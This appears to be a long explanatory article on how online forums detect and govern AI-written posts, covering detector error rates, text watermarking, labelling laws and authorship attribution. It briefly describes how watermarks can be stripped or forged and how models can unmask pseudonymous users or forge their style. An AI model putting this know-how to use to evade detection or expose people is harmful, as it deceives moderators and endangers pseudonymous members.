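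Moderators objected when a company executive told the press that detectors had led to "unnecessary suspensions". Mad Scientist replied in *Dear SE, please stop disparaging the moderators in the press* that detectors might have contributed to a decision, but that moderators decided by analysing the posts themselves. The company had told moderators privately that it couldn't be sure the suspensions were right, a much weaker claim than that they were wrong. A Stack Overflow moderator said it had been obvious since about the second week that detectors were unreliable, and that most or all of the site's moderators had given them no weight in removing posts.

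The moderators were right that their error rate isn't the same as a detector's. But nobody had measured theirs, and people without much experience of AI writing do little better than chance at identifying it in tests. The memo also raised a problem that manual review doesn't remove, which is that users had learned what AI answers sounded like partly from detectors' verdicts and could have picked up the detectors' mistakes.

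### The strike and the settlement

On May 30 the company published a shorter, milder version of the memo. Moderators had seen both versions but couldn't publicly explain how strict the private one was. They wrote in an open letter, reported in IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023), that the private guidance stopped them from acting on AI content in nearly all cases. The strike began on June 5. Moderators and many other users stopped reviewing posts, and volunteers switched off a tool that caught spam across the network, so spam and unreviewed posts piled up.

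Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (2025), in *AI Didn't Start the Fire*, studied 2,070 messages about the strike and interviewed 14 current and former users, moderators and employees. They found that the AI policy had inflamed a conflict that began years earlier. In 2019 the company had removed a well-known moderator without warning, and several others had resigned in protest. Since then, users had complained of vague announcements and of decisions made without them. One former moderator said that the same AI problem wouldn't have caused a strike in 2015. Two days after the strike began, the company's chief executive worsened the conflict by pushing to stop releasing public copies of the network's content.

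The strike is poor evidence that moderators wanted to keep their detectors, because many of them agreed with the company that the tools were unreliable. They objected to a secret rule that covered far more than detectors and, in their view, made the ban impossible to enforce.

The two sides reached an agreement on August 2. Moderators could again remove posts for AI use if they found several weak signs or one strong sign, meaning something that almost never occurs in human writing. Suspensions would follow the usual steps, starting with a warning. Moderators also got at least seven business days to comment on any new binding policy for the network, and the company could no longer order them to act against users based only on a private rule.

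In the interim policy that followed, Stack Exchange withdrew the memo, and the executive responsible for it apologised to moderators who felt it had accused them of racism. Moderators don't have to file evidence each time, but they must be able to provide it if staff ask. Staff can now check a decision against an agreed list, which addresses the problem with appeals.

The list is private at the moderators' request, because publishing it would help people avoid detection. The company also keeps a private list of evidence it won't accept. A suspended user therefore can't tell from the public policy whether a detector score counted, and has to trust staff to check. Stack Exchange keeps its exact rules on voting fraud private for the same reason, but staff have records of votes, whereas no record shows whether a person or an AI wrote an answer.

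The negotiators also agreed that the company would test how well moderators recognise AI text, a figure that had been missing throughout the dispute. The company also agreed to warn users about the ban, because moderators had found that many of the people they sanctioned didn't know about it. In early 2024, the company reported on a trial of a warning banner on Stack Overflow (Stack Exchange, 2024). People who saw the banner posted about as many answers as people who didn't, and moderators and users flagged fewer of their posts as AI. Some of them may have disguised AI text better, but the banner costs almost nothing and can't lead to a false accusation.

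### What the bans achieved

Eighteen Stack Exchange sites had banned AI answers by April 2023, and their moderators enforced the bans using detectors and their own judgment. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) compared changes in activity on these sites with changes on similar sites that had no ban. After a ban, the number of questions rose by 13% on average, while the share that got an accepted answer within the usual time fell by 3.3%. The number of answers per question didn't change.

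Both effects appeared only on sites outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Questions increased most on topics where AI is less reliable and people value contact with each other. Answers slowed on topics where AI does well and contact matters less. Ma and colleagues also found that after a ban, people wrote longer and more personal questions and answers, which take more time to write.

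These results don't show that the ban helped Stack Overflow itself. An earlier study, based mostly on Stack Overflow data, found that both questions and answers declined after the ban. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the rule from the effect of enforcing it. Users may have asked more because they expected human answers, even if moderators missed most of the AI-written ones.

### Wikipedia's visible faults

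Wikipedia's editors usually discuss for about a week whether to delete an article. In clear cases an administrator can delete it without discussion, which is called speedy deletion. In August 2025 the English Wikipedia added a speedy deletion criterion, G15, for AI-generated pages. It applies when a page contains signs that nobody checked the chatbot's output, such as sentences addressed to the chatbot's user, references to books or papers that don't exist, or citations that make no sense.

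An administrator acting without a discussion needs evidence that other people can confirm. Anyone can search a library catalogue for a cited book, but someone who doubts a detector score can only run the detector again. An article with invented references is also unreliable whoever wrote it, so a mistake about authorship matters less. But a human author might have mistyped a reference or cited a page that has since disappeared, so the administrator has to check that the source never existed.

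G15 misses AI articles without such obvious faults. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that helps university classes write for Wikipedia, used Pangram in 2025 to find AI text in its participants' work. Few of the articles that Pangram flagged had invented sources. More often, the source was real but didn't support the sentence citing it, and finding that out requires reading the source. The detector helped staff choose which articles to check, and the check gave them a reason to act that didn't depend on the score.

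A guideline from March 2026 goes further than G15 by barring editors from using language models to write or rewrite articles, apart from limited help such as copyediting their own text or translating. The ban covers AI text with no visible faults, so editors again have to work out how to prove who wrote something. Style alone isn't enough to justify sanctions against an editor, because some people naturally write like chatbots.

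Wikipedia also adopted a rule in 2026 on presumptive removal, which means removing suspect text without proving that AI wrote each passage. A wrong removal is annoying for the author, but it is easier to undo than a suspension because the old version stays in the page's history and another editor can restore it.

### Reddit's checks on accounts

Reddit permits AI-written posts across the site but lets individual communities set stricter rules. Lloyd and colleagues interviewed moderators in 2023 and found that their rules varied widely. In r/WritingPrompts, where people write stories, users could expect a ban for using AI. A moderator of r/itookapicture accepted AI as long as nobody used it to deceive, and one from r/ChangeMyView accepted a post that was mostly the author's own words, "just sort of juiced up by ChatGPT."

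The last two rules depend on how much the author contributed or what they intended, and a detector can't measure either. At best it can show that AI changed the wording. So even with a perfect detector, a moderator who tolerates some AI help would have to ask the author.

In March 2026 Reddit introduced two measures against undisclosed bots. It gives accounts that use automation in permitted ways an "[App]" label. If an account behaves as if automated, for example by posting unusually fast, Reddit can ask the user to confirm that a person is behind it. A user flagged by mistake can pass this check, whereas a person falsely accused of using ChatGPT usually can't prove their innocence.

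The check establishes that an account has a human owner, but not who writes its posts. Someone who pastes in chatbot answers by hand would pass. The researchers who secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview might also have passed, since people controlled those accounts. Moderators of a subreddit that bans AI text therefore still have to judge the text.

### Two forums that act on scores

LessWrong, a discussion forum with many posts about AI, has given a detector more power than any of the larger sites have. Under its March 2026 policy, authors must put AI-written text in a labelled block. The site scans the rest and automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold. It already did this to new users' posts, but has now extended the check to established users and lowered the threshold. Authors may use AI for research and light editing, but not to rewrite several sentences in a row.

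The moderators' main reason is that a post should be a person's own testimony. If an author writes "I was surprised by this", readers should be able to trust that somebody was surprised. One moderator added that authors are bad at judging whether they stand behind text a model wrote for them.

LessWrong's written rule and its automatic detector don't always give the same result. An established author said that AI had helped substantially with four popular posts and that the policy seemed to require labels on them. A moderator replied that all four looked fine and that the detector wouldn't have flagged any of them. An author who follows the written rule closely may therefore label text that others could publish without a label. Authors who have used AI heavily but stand behind the result can ask the moderators for permission before publishing.

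The EA Forum (2026), where people discuss how to do the most good, uses detector scores more leniently. It first asked authors to disclose AI writing, but this failed because people who had used AI only for research added needless warnings, while others posted low-effort AI text and claimed to have edited it substantially. Since July 2026, Pangram has scored each new post, and the site adds one of three labels ("Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written") or none.

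The moderators set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI text get no label. Authors can see their label before posting and can dispute it with the moderators. The preview protects honest authors from being wrongly labeled in public, but also lets someone reword AI text until the label disappears. The moderators had already used Pangram privately and call it "remarkably accurate", but the announcement gives no error rates.

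### Proof, decisions and the cost of mistakes

The table compares the evidence each community acts on with what a mistake costs an honest author.

| Community | Main evidence | Who decides | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, under the May 2023 memo | The author's admission | Moderators | Very few false accusations, but most AI posts stay up |
| Stack Exchange, since August 2023 | One strong sign or several weak ones, from a private list | Moderators; staff can review | A removed post, then a warning or suspension |
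| Wikipedia, G15 | Faults visible on the page | An administrator | A deleted article |
| Reddit, human check | Account behaviour | Reddit | Having to confirm that you are a person |
| LessWrong | A detector score | Software; moderators can make exceptions | A rejected post |
| EA Forum | A detector score | Software; authors can dispute | A wrong label |

When the EA Forum mislabels a post as AI-written, the harm is small. The post stays up, readers can judge it for themselves, and the author keeps their account and can ask for a correction. The author may still lose readers, since some members say they don't read AI-written posts. A detector score is much weaker grounds for the kind of 30-day suspension Stack Overflow allowed in early 2023 than for a label.

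Detector mistakes do more harm on LessWrong. The software keeps rejected posts off the forum without anyone reading them first, and LessWrong lists them publicly with the reason, so other people can see the accusation. The author can contact the moderators, and an established member may not be bothered by one wrong rejection. But a newcomer whose first post is wrongly rejected might never come back, and the moderators wouldn't learn that the detector had made a mistake.

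Stack Exchange's earlier rule set a standard of proof that required users to admit to using AI. This protected honest users almost completely, but dishonest users could get around it by staying silent. The settlement lets moderators catch more AI posts and allows for occasional mistakes. Nobody has published how often moderators are wrong, so it is unknown how much the change has harmed honest users.

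## What else can show where a post came from?

Hidden watermarks, chatbot formatting habits, a particular model's style and an author's drafts can all help show where a post came from, but as of December 2026, volunteer moderators can rely on few of them. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all watermark at least some of their chatbots' text, and EU law now requires machine-readable marks. But watermarks are weaker in short or rewritten posts, and Anthropic and OpenAI let only approved organisations check for theirs. General-purpose models can often identify which company's model wrote an AI text. They can also identify the person behind many comments by very active Reddit users, which threatens pseudonymous members more than it helps moderators.

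### How a text watermark works

The simplest text watermarks need a secret key, a long random number that the chatbot's developer keeps. Before the model picks each word, a program combines the key with the previous word and uses the result to mark part of the vocabulary, say half, as favoured. A different previous word gives a different half. The program then makes the favoured words slightly more likely, and the model chooses as usual.

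Suppose the text so far is "The new version is quite", and the model would pick "slow" 50% of the time and "sluggish" 30%. If the key marks "sluggish" as a favoured word after "quite", the program might raise its chance to 40%. Either word reads well, but a long answer ends up with more favoured words than chance would produce.

Anyone with the key can work out which words were favoured at each point and count them, without access to the model. If n is the number of words, γ the share of the vocabulary that is favoured and G the number of favoured words found, the test computes

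z = (G − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ))

The top line is the surplus of favoured words, and the bottom line is the amount by which the count typically varies by chance. For a 200-word post with half the vocabulary favoured, chance alone would give about 100 favoured words. If the test finds 130, then

z = (130 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 30 / 7.07 ≈ 4.2

An unwatermarked post would reach a count that high about once in 75,000 tries. (The usual normal approximation gives once in 90,000.)

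That calculation treats each word as separate evidence, which fails when a writer repeats a phrase. If "the" happens to be favoured after "in", someone who writes "in the" ten times scores ten favoured words for one coincidence. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026) therefore counts each distinct pair of context and word once, and uses the exact probability instead of z. This corrected calculation still assumes that the favoured lists for different contexts are independent.

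If that holds, a watermark has a big advantage over an ordinary detector. The key doesn't depend on anyone's writing style, so formal or non-native writers shouldn't be falsely flagged more often than other people.

The companies use more elaborate versions. Google's SynthID-Text runs a kind of tournament between candidate words, which favours those with higher scores under the key. Anthropic uses a version of the same method. Its *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the key and the preceding few words settle choices that a random number would otherwise settle, so Claude only picks words it could have picked anyway. OpenAI's method, textGrain, limits how much randomness the watermark uses, so that the chatbot repeats itself less. According to *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026), this method also makes the watermark harder to find.

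### Short, edited and predictable text

In the example, 65% of the words were favoured. The table shows how much weaker the same share is in a shorter post.

| Words | Favoured words found | z | Chance of this result without a watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 26 | 1.9 | 1 in 25 |
| 100 | 65 | 3.0 | 1 in 570 |
| 200 | 130 | 4.2 | 1 in 75,000 |

A moderator who accepted the 40-word result as proof would wrongly flag about 400 of every 10,000 human posts of that length.

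Editing removes a larger share of the signal than of the words. Suppose someone replaces 50 of the 200 words, chosen at random. A remaining word still counts as evidence only if the word before it also remains, because the test needs both. About 56% of the original pairs (0.75 × 0.75) survive, so the expected number of favoured words drops from 130 to about 117, and z drops from 4.2 to 2.4. If the key used the four previous words instead of one, only 24% of the evidence would survive and z would be about 1.

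OpenAI's own tests show a similar weakness. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the company's detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages (roughly 150 words) and 95% of 400-token ones, with the false positive rate set at 1%. After a quarter of the words were changed, it found the watermark in only 17%. Detection was also much worse in mathematics, where the model has less freedom to choose its words.

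At the 80% and 1% rates, about two-thirds of the flags would be right on a forum where 2.5% of posts come from the watermarked model.

Anthropic gives the example of "2 + 2 =", which has only one sensible continuation, so the model has no choice of words that could carry a watermark. Much computer code also has to be exact, so a watermark is likely to be weak in the posts that a programming forum gets most.

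People can also remove a watermark on purpose. United Nations University describes an attack that rewrites only the words where the model had the most choice, which removes most of the signal and keeps the meaning. Someone who learned to imitate the watermark could also forge it, making an innocent person's post look AI-written. A study for the European Commission (2026) includes resistance to forgery among its criteria for judging these methods.

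Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the largest gap in watermarking. The program that picks the words adds the watermark, so someone who runs such a model on their own computer can use a program that doesn't add one.

The absence of a watermark is therefore almost no evidence of who wrote a post. Finding one is better evidence, but according to Anthropic, it can show only that Claude was probably involved at some point, not whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. A translation by Claude carries the watermark because Claude chose every word. A member who writes an answer in Polish and posts Claude's English version could be flagged even though the content is entirely theirs, while a member who only had their commas corrected probably wouldn't be.

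### Who watermarks text, and who can check

According to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026), Google has watermarked text in Gemini's consumer products since 2024. About 190 organisations, including Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, have signed a voluntary EU code of practice on marking AI content. Signing commits a company to the code but doesn't show that its text watermark already works.

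Anthropic has gone furthest in watermarking text. Its help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models with text watermarks, including several released before the EU deadline, and the company applies the watermarks worldwide. Six of the older models may not carry the watermark reliably if a developer changes the settings that control how the model picks words.

OpenAI announced its text watermark on October 5, 2026. It planned to add the watermark to eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU over the following weeks, but not elsewhere by default, so an answer copied from ChatGPT in Canada would normally have no watermark. Developers using OpenAI's API can turn it on in any country.

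Even when a post has a watermark, most moderators can't check for it. In August, Anthropic said it would soon offer a tool for checking text, but by early December the tool was still in a private preview, limited to groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and some businesses. OpenAI accepts applications only from researchers and expert organisations because it worries about missed watermarks and false positives. Each company also has its own key, so even a moderator with full access would have to check a post against every company's detector.

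Some users object to watermarks because they fear being secretly identified. A watermark could in principle carry an account number, but Anthropic says nothing in its mark can reveal a user, an organisation or a chat. OpenAI's detector reports only whether it found the company's watermark. A moderator who got a positive result would learn which company's model was involved but not who used it.

### What labelling laws require

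Three sets of rules now require labels or hidden marks on AI content. They differ in whether they cover plain text and in what they require of the sites where people post AI content.

| Rules | Plain text covered? | Duty on AI providers | Duty on platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Yes | Machine-readable marks | None to check members' posts |
| China's labelling measures | Yes | Visible labels and hidden data in files | Check for marks and label posts |
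| California's AI Transparency Act | No, only images, video and audio | Marks in files and a free detection tool | From 2027, large platforms must show origin data |

The EU duty took effect on August 2, 2026 for new systems. An amending regulation gave providers until December 2 for systems already on the market (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). That extension has now ended. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

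Article 50 exempts tools that only help with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user wrote. It also requires a visible disclosure on some AI text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This duty doesn't apply to personal, non-professional use, so a hobbyist who pastes a chatbot's answer into a forum doesn't have to disclose it under the Act, though the forum can require it.

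The marking system largely excludes short posts too. According to United Nations University, the code of practice doesn't cover text under 200 tokens. A typical 80-word comment is about half that length. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that the drafters discussed this limit with major providers because watermarking can harm the quality of very short texts. Companies may still watermark shorter answers, but the test would have little text to analyze.

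China's measures, in force since September 2025, require much more of platforms. Providers must add visible labels to AI content that might mislead the public, and hidden labels to a file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with it. Users must declare AI content when they post it. Platforms must check the metadata and, depending on the evidence, label posts as AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected of being AI-generated. They must use the "suspected" label if they find traces of AI generation but no hidden label or declaration.

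Metadata helps little with forum posts because it is lost when someone copies text from a chatbot. For plain text, a Chinese platform must therefore rely mostly on users' honesty or on some form of detection. Under the measures, a platform labels a post it suspects is AI-generated.

An amendment moved the start of California's law from January to August 2, 2026. The law applies to AI providers with more than a million monthly users. From January 2027, large social media sites, search engines and similar platforms must show users any standard origin data attached to a file. The law doesn't cover text, so it won't help a moderator who suspects that AI wrote an answer.

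### Formatting as a clue

A chatbot's formatting can also survive pasting, and checking it doesn't require a key or the company's cooperation. In *SurfacePrint*, Zhang, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) built a detector that ignores what the words mean and uses 97 features of punctuation, spacing and markup, such as bold text, long dashes and the symbols around formulas. They tested it on text by 17 models and on human posts from Stack Exchange and Reddit.

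The detector's average AUROC was 0.983, compared with 0.950 for Fast-DetectGPT. Its AUROC was higher on newer models, rising from 0.937 on GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.997 on GPT-5.4 mini, while Fast-DetectGPT's fell from 0.953 to 0.894. Companies have trained recent chatbots to produce neatly formatted answers, which seems to have made the chatbots' formatting more distinctive even as their word choices became harder for Fast-DetectGPT to recognise.

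Much of the signal came from spaces and line breaks. Without them, the average fell from 0.983 to 0.889. Researchers often lose or change these details when they store old posts, so part of the higher score may reflect how the human posts were saved rather than how people typed them. A forum's text editor can also add or remove formatting.

Anyone can remove chatbot formatting in seconds. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against using their detector as the only evidence in a serious decision. Many people also use long dashes and bold text in their own writing, and some phones insert curly quotation marks automatically.

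### Naming the company behind a text

General-purpose models can also use a text's style alone to predict which company's model wrote it. In the December 2026 study by Desai and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each identified the right company for 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, and Claude Fable 5.2 did slightly better. On texts by eight other companies' models, Fable 5.2 was right 35% of the time, Opus 5.5 20% and Gemini 4 Argon 12%.

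The models' explanations linked GPT to hedged claims and short, quotable lines; Claude to dry wit and quiet endings; and Gemini to piled-up adjectives, clichés and invented quotations.

The results were much worse for exact versions. Fable 5.2 identified the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same company, probably because it had seen more of that model's writing in training.

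Even if a moderator could show that a group of spam accounts all use the same model, that wouldn't connect them to one operator, because millions of people use the same few chatbots. A detector's answer of "Claude" could also be wrong, since detectors usually mistake the open models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 for Claude. Operators of large bot networks have good reason to choose open models, which are the hardest to identify.

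The question put to the models also assumed that an AI had written the text. A moderator who asks it about a human post may well get a company's name anyway, so the answer isn't evidence that the post is AI-written.

### Naming the person behind a text

The same study tested whether models could name human authors. Desai and colleagues collected 1,258 recent Reddit comments by 860 users and gave each model one comment at a time, without web access, a list of candidates or writing samples. Fable 5.2 named the right username for 31% of the comments. The comments were all newer than its training data, so it must have identified the writers from what it had learned about them during training.

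Accuracy depended heavily on how much a person had posted in that community (subreddit) over the previous 12 months:

| Posts and comments in the subreddit | Right username, Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| 1–50 | 13% |
| More than 500 | 69% |

Accuracy also varied between communities. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 79% of comments in r/cpp, a programming community, but only 13% in r/AskAnthropology. Desai and colleagues suggest that AI companies may have trained their models on more text from programming communities.

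The results give moderators little support for using Fable 5.2 to check whether a newcomer is really a banned member with a new account. The study tested comments from people's usual accounts, not from accounts they had opened to hide who they were. Fable 5.2 also declined to give a name for only about 7% of all the texts in the authorship tests, even though it was almost never right about people with no recent activity in a subreddit. A moderator who asks about a real newcomer will therefore probably get somebody else's name.

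A model's stated confidence helps separate good guesses from bad ones. On the public texts, which included reviews, papers and stories as well as Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time when its stated confidence was at least 25%. That is very accurate for a guess among so many possible authors, but a moderator who banned people on that basis would still be wrong about one time in eight.

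A match could also be a forgery. Given only the username and subreddit, Opus 5.5 wrote two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit accounts. For 166 accounts, it reported being familiar with the user and had also recognised their real comments. For 45% of these 166, it then attributed at least one of its own imitations to the user. Someone could use the same method to make a respected member look like the author of an abusive post.

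The risk for members is more serious. Many people use one name for their hobby and another to ask about an illness, a divorce or an employer. If a model can recognise their style, anyone who can pay for a query could try to link the two, without hacking an account or asking the site for its records. The usernames could also lead to a legal name, because people often reuse them or mention personal details under them. Models can also name people directly. Fable 5.2 identified the writers of 55% of 15,136 anonymous peer reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference, although neither the reviews nor their writers' names had ever been public.

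The most active members are the most exposed, and they can do little about it. Deleting old posts doesn't remove them from models that have already learned from them. Rewriting a comment with AI to hide who wrote it helps only partly, and lowered Opus 5.5's accuracy on Reddit comments from 16.8% to 10.4%. On a forum that bans AI text, doing so would also break the rules and might set off a detector.

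Moderators who send posts to an outside model to check for AI use should therefore be careful about asking who wrote a post, since the answer might expose a member who has done nothing wrong. They can ask whether AI wrote it without revealing anything about the author.

### Drafts and edit histories

An accused member can offer a record of how they wrote the post, which detectors don't use. Google Docs and many other word processors save earlier versions with the time of each change. If those versions show the text growing over an hour, with sentences deleted and revised, they are good evidence that a person wrote it.

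A post's draft history can suggest that a person wrote it but can't prove it, because someone can type out a chatbot's answer by hand and make a few changes along the way. Still, faking a convincing history takes effort, and most people who paste in AI answers are trying to save effort.

A missing history is much weaker evidence of AI use than a convincing history is of human authorship. Suppose, for illustration, that a moderator thinks a disputed post is equally likely to be human or AI, and that half of honest authors can show a convincing history, compared with 2% of people who used AI. If the member produces one, the probability that AI wrote the post drops from 50% to about 4%. If they can't, it rises only to about 66%, because half of honest authors can't produce one either.

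Many honest authors write straight into the comment box, often on a phone, and keep no drafts. Site records have the same gap, as Stack Exchange found with its saved drafts. On a wiki, the public edit history contains only the versions an editor saved. A long article that appears in a single edit may have been written by a chatbot or by a person who worked on it carefully offline for a week.

Asking for drafts also puts the burden on the accused member, who has to find the files, explain them and perhaps show a stranger their real name or private notes to defend a post they wrote for free. A member whose natural writing keeps triggering the detector would have to keep a record of how they wrote every post, which other members would not need to do.

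## How should a community that uses a detector write its rules?

A community should decide how many wrongly flagged posts it can accept before it chooses a detector. A score alone should trigger only actions that are easy to undo. The community can check a detector against its limit using its own old posts. If a forum gets 10,000 posts a week and the detector flags none of 2,000 old ones, it could still wrongly flag about 15 new posts a week. Those errors do little harm if a moderator reads each flagged post, but they are serious if the software suspends the people who posted them.

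### Rules that don't need a detector

Doing without a detector costs nothing and keeps members' posts on the site. But people still accuse each other, and they make mistakes too. In r/RealOrAI, a Reddit community where members judge whether images and other media are AI-generated, *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) found that guesses were right 72.3% of the time. Members leaned towards false alarms by about 2.3 to 1, and false alarms became more common as the community matured.

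Under a rule about quality, a moderator can remove a wrong answer without deciding whether a person or an AI wrote it. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that many large platforms already treat AI posts as ordinary posts under their existing rules. But somebody still has to find the mistakes, and that work overwhelmed Stack Overflow's volunteers in 2022. Quality rules also do little for a community whose members want to talk to people, since a correct and polite chatbot reply doesn't break them.

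Requiring members to disclose AI use lets readers decide for themselves, but it makes readers trust honest members less. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026), a study of AI labels on images, cites 13 experiments in which people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI, even when disclosure was compulsory. Members who don't disclose their AI use avoid this loss of trust. Required disclosure therefore suits communities that don't look down on AI help, but it is a poor way to catch people who hide it.

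### Three ways to use a detector

The most cautious way to use a detector is to put the highest-scoring posts at the top of the moderators' queue. A false positive then wastes a few minutes of a volunteer's time. However, a moderator who has just seen a score of "98% AI" may find signs of AI in any post.

A community can also treat a score as one piece of evidence. Karr and colleagues recommend weighing it alongside drafts, revision histories, disclosed AI use and the author's own explanation. An invented reference or six long answers in ten minutes would be strong further evidence, but stiff prose would add little, since it may be what caused the detector to flag the text.

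Automatic removal takes no volunteer time and treats everyone alike. LessWrong admitted that it had enforced its earlier AI rule fairly consistently on new users but "very inconsistently" on existing ones. The site also gets far more AI text from newcomers than anyone would want to read. Ruby (2026), in *I spent $715 trying to claim the Pangram bounty*, reports that Pangram flagged 74% of a sample of new users' posts from 2026, compared with 6% of established users' posts. In 2024 the shares were 16% and 3%. (Each figure comes from about 80 posts.)

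With that much AI text among first posts, nearly all flags on them should be right unless newcomers' own writing sets off the detector unusually often. But nobody reads removed posts, so repeated false flags on the same author go unnoticed. A forum with a similar flood could have the software hold a newcomer's first post until a moderator reviews it, which would stop the flood and leave the final decision to a person.

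### Fixing the false positive rate first

Jabarian and Imas use the term "policy cap" for the highest false positive rate that an organisation will tolerate. The organisation chooses the cap, adjusts each detector's threshold until its false positive rate on a set of human texts is within the cap, and then compares how much AI text each detector still catches. This allows a fair comparison even though a score of 0.8 means different things on different tools.

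The table shows the result for their mid-2025 detectors. Each range covers text by four generators.

| Detector | AI texts caught at a 0.5% cap | AI texts caught at a 1% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | over 99% | over 99% |
| Originality.ai | 77–99% | 86–99.6% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 97–99.8% |
| RoBERTa | under 1% | under 1% |

GPTZero is useless under the 0.5% cap but excellent under the looser one. It flagged 0.71% of the human passages at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so its scores must bunch at the two ends of the scale. About 14 human passages apparently scored as high as the AI ones, and the only way to clear them was to flag nothing. With so few flagged out of 1,992, GPTZero's true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 1.2%, so a forum that rejected it for failing the 0.5% cap might be rejecting it because of bad luck in the sample.

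Jabarian and Imas also tried a cap of 0.01% on wrong flags, but 1,992 passages are too few to test it. A single wrong flag among them gives a rate of 0.05%, which was Pangram's rate.

### Testing the detector on old posts

A forum can run a better test for its own purposes by using its archive of members' posts. Posts from before November 2022 are almost certainly human-written, so every flag on them counts as a false positive. *SITO* (2026), which studies a tool that screens for harmful content rather than AI text, also advises platforms to measure false positives on a sample of their own traffic.

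Suppose the moderators draw 2,000 old posts at random and the detector flags none of them. If the true false positive rate is f, the probability of that result is

(1 − f)²⁰⁰⁰

At a rate of 0.15%, the chance of a test with no flags is about 5%. A higher rate would make that result even less likely, so the moderators can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.15%. This is an example of the rule of three, which is that after zero flags in n posts, the rate could still be as high as about 3/n.

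If 250 of the forum's 10,000 weekly posts are AI-written, the other 9,750 are written by people, and 0.15% of those is about 15 posts. The table extends the calculation to tests that do produce flags.

| Flags in 2,000 old posts | Rate in the test | Highest plausible rate (95% confidence) | Wrongly flagged posts a week, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.15% | 15 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.31% | 31 |
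| 4 | 0.2% | 0.46% | 45 |
| 5 | 0.25% | 0.53% | 51 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.85% | 83 |

A forum with a 0.5% cap should therefore accept a detector that flags four of the old posts and reject one that flags five. If the moderators adjust the threshold to get a better result, they need to check the new threshold on posts they haven't used yet.

LessWrong has come close to running this test. Ruby, a member of its team, wanted to be fair to users who said they hadn't used AI, and ran Pangram on 1,226 passages from before 2020, chosen because they seemed likely to trigger it. Pangram flagged none, which puts the highest plausible false-positive rate for such passages at about 0.24%. It also flagged none of another 631 passages from 2020 to 2022. The older set had 658 authors and the newer one had 389. The number of authors matters as much as the number of passages, because false positives may cluster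 on a few people. Testing one post per member is therefore safer than testing 2,000 posts by 50 regulars, which would reveal little about everyone else.

"No false positives" can also describe the result of a much weaker test. Whitcomb (2026), in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, cites a check of 150 older Pan African Review articles, none of which Pangram flagged. By the rule of three, the false-positive rate for such articles could still be as high as 2%. Likewise, if only 200 of the 2,000 old posts in a forum are by non-native English speakers, a clean result allows a rate of up to 1.5% for them.

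The detector may also have trained on a public forum's old posts, so a forum with an old members-only section could draw some of its sample from there. VeryFinePrint tested Pangram for this kind of memorisation by scanning 45 old books that had no digital edition. Of 8,029 passages, Pangram labelled three "AI-assisted" and one "AI". It was right about all four, because the AI software that turned the scans into text had invented tables on blank pages. This is good evidence that Pangram doesn't rely on memorised text, at least for books. It also shows the value of checking each flagged post before counting it as an error.

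Even a clean archive test can't rule out a higher rate on what members write now.

### Testing it again on each new model

The archive contains no AI text, so it can't measure recall. A program that answered "human" every time would pass the test perfectly.

To measure recall, the moderators can take 200 old questions and have a new model answer them, using prompts a member might use and asking for answers of the length members usually write. If the detector catches 180 of the answers, its recall on that model is probably between 85% and 93%. The forum has to repeat this test for each major model release, and should include some answers written in a casual style, which are harder to detect.

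Free software can help with this. *MGTEVAL* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that takes a user's own human texts, has a chosen model write AI counterparts, and compares 26 detectors from the research literature. It reports recall, the share of AI texts caught, at false positive rates of 1% and 0.1%. In the paper's demonstration, a detector called TOCSIN caught 79% of the AI texts at the 1% rate and none at the 0.1% rate. The test had only about 100 human texts, so the 0.1% rate meant no false positives in 100, and by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. A forum that uses the platform should upload far more than 100 human posts.

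The detector changes too. Epoch AI notes that makers can update their detectors without notice, and *SITO* recommends storing the system's version with every decision. A forum should also store the score, the date and the exact text it scanned. Without these records, moderators hearing an appeal may not know that the result came from a version that has since been replaced. Moderators should rerun both tests whenever the version changes.

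### What 15 wrong flags a week would do

If a flag only sends a post to a moderator, the 15 flagged human posts add little work. A detector with 97% recall would also flag about 243 AI posts, so the moderators would read 258 posts a week. At two minutes each, that takes about eight and a half hours, nearly all of it spent on AI posts.

If the software removes flagged posts, the forum could lose about 760 human-written posts a year. If moderators review those posts first and wrongly confirm one flag in five, the number falls to about 150. If the software suspends each author for 30 days, about 60 innocent members could be suspended at any time.

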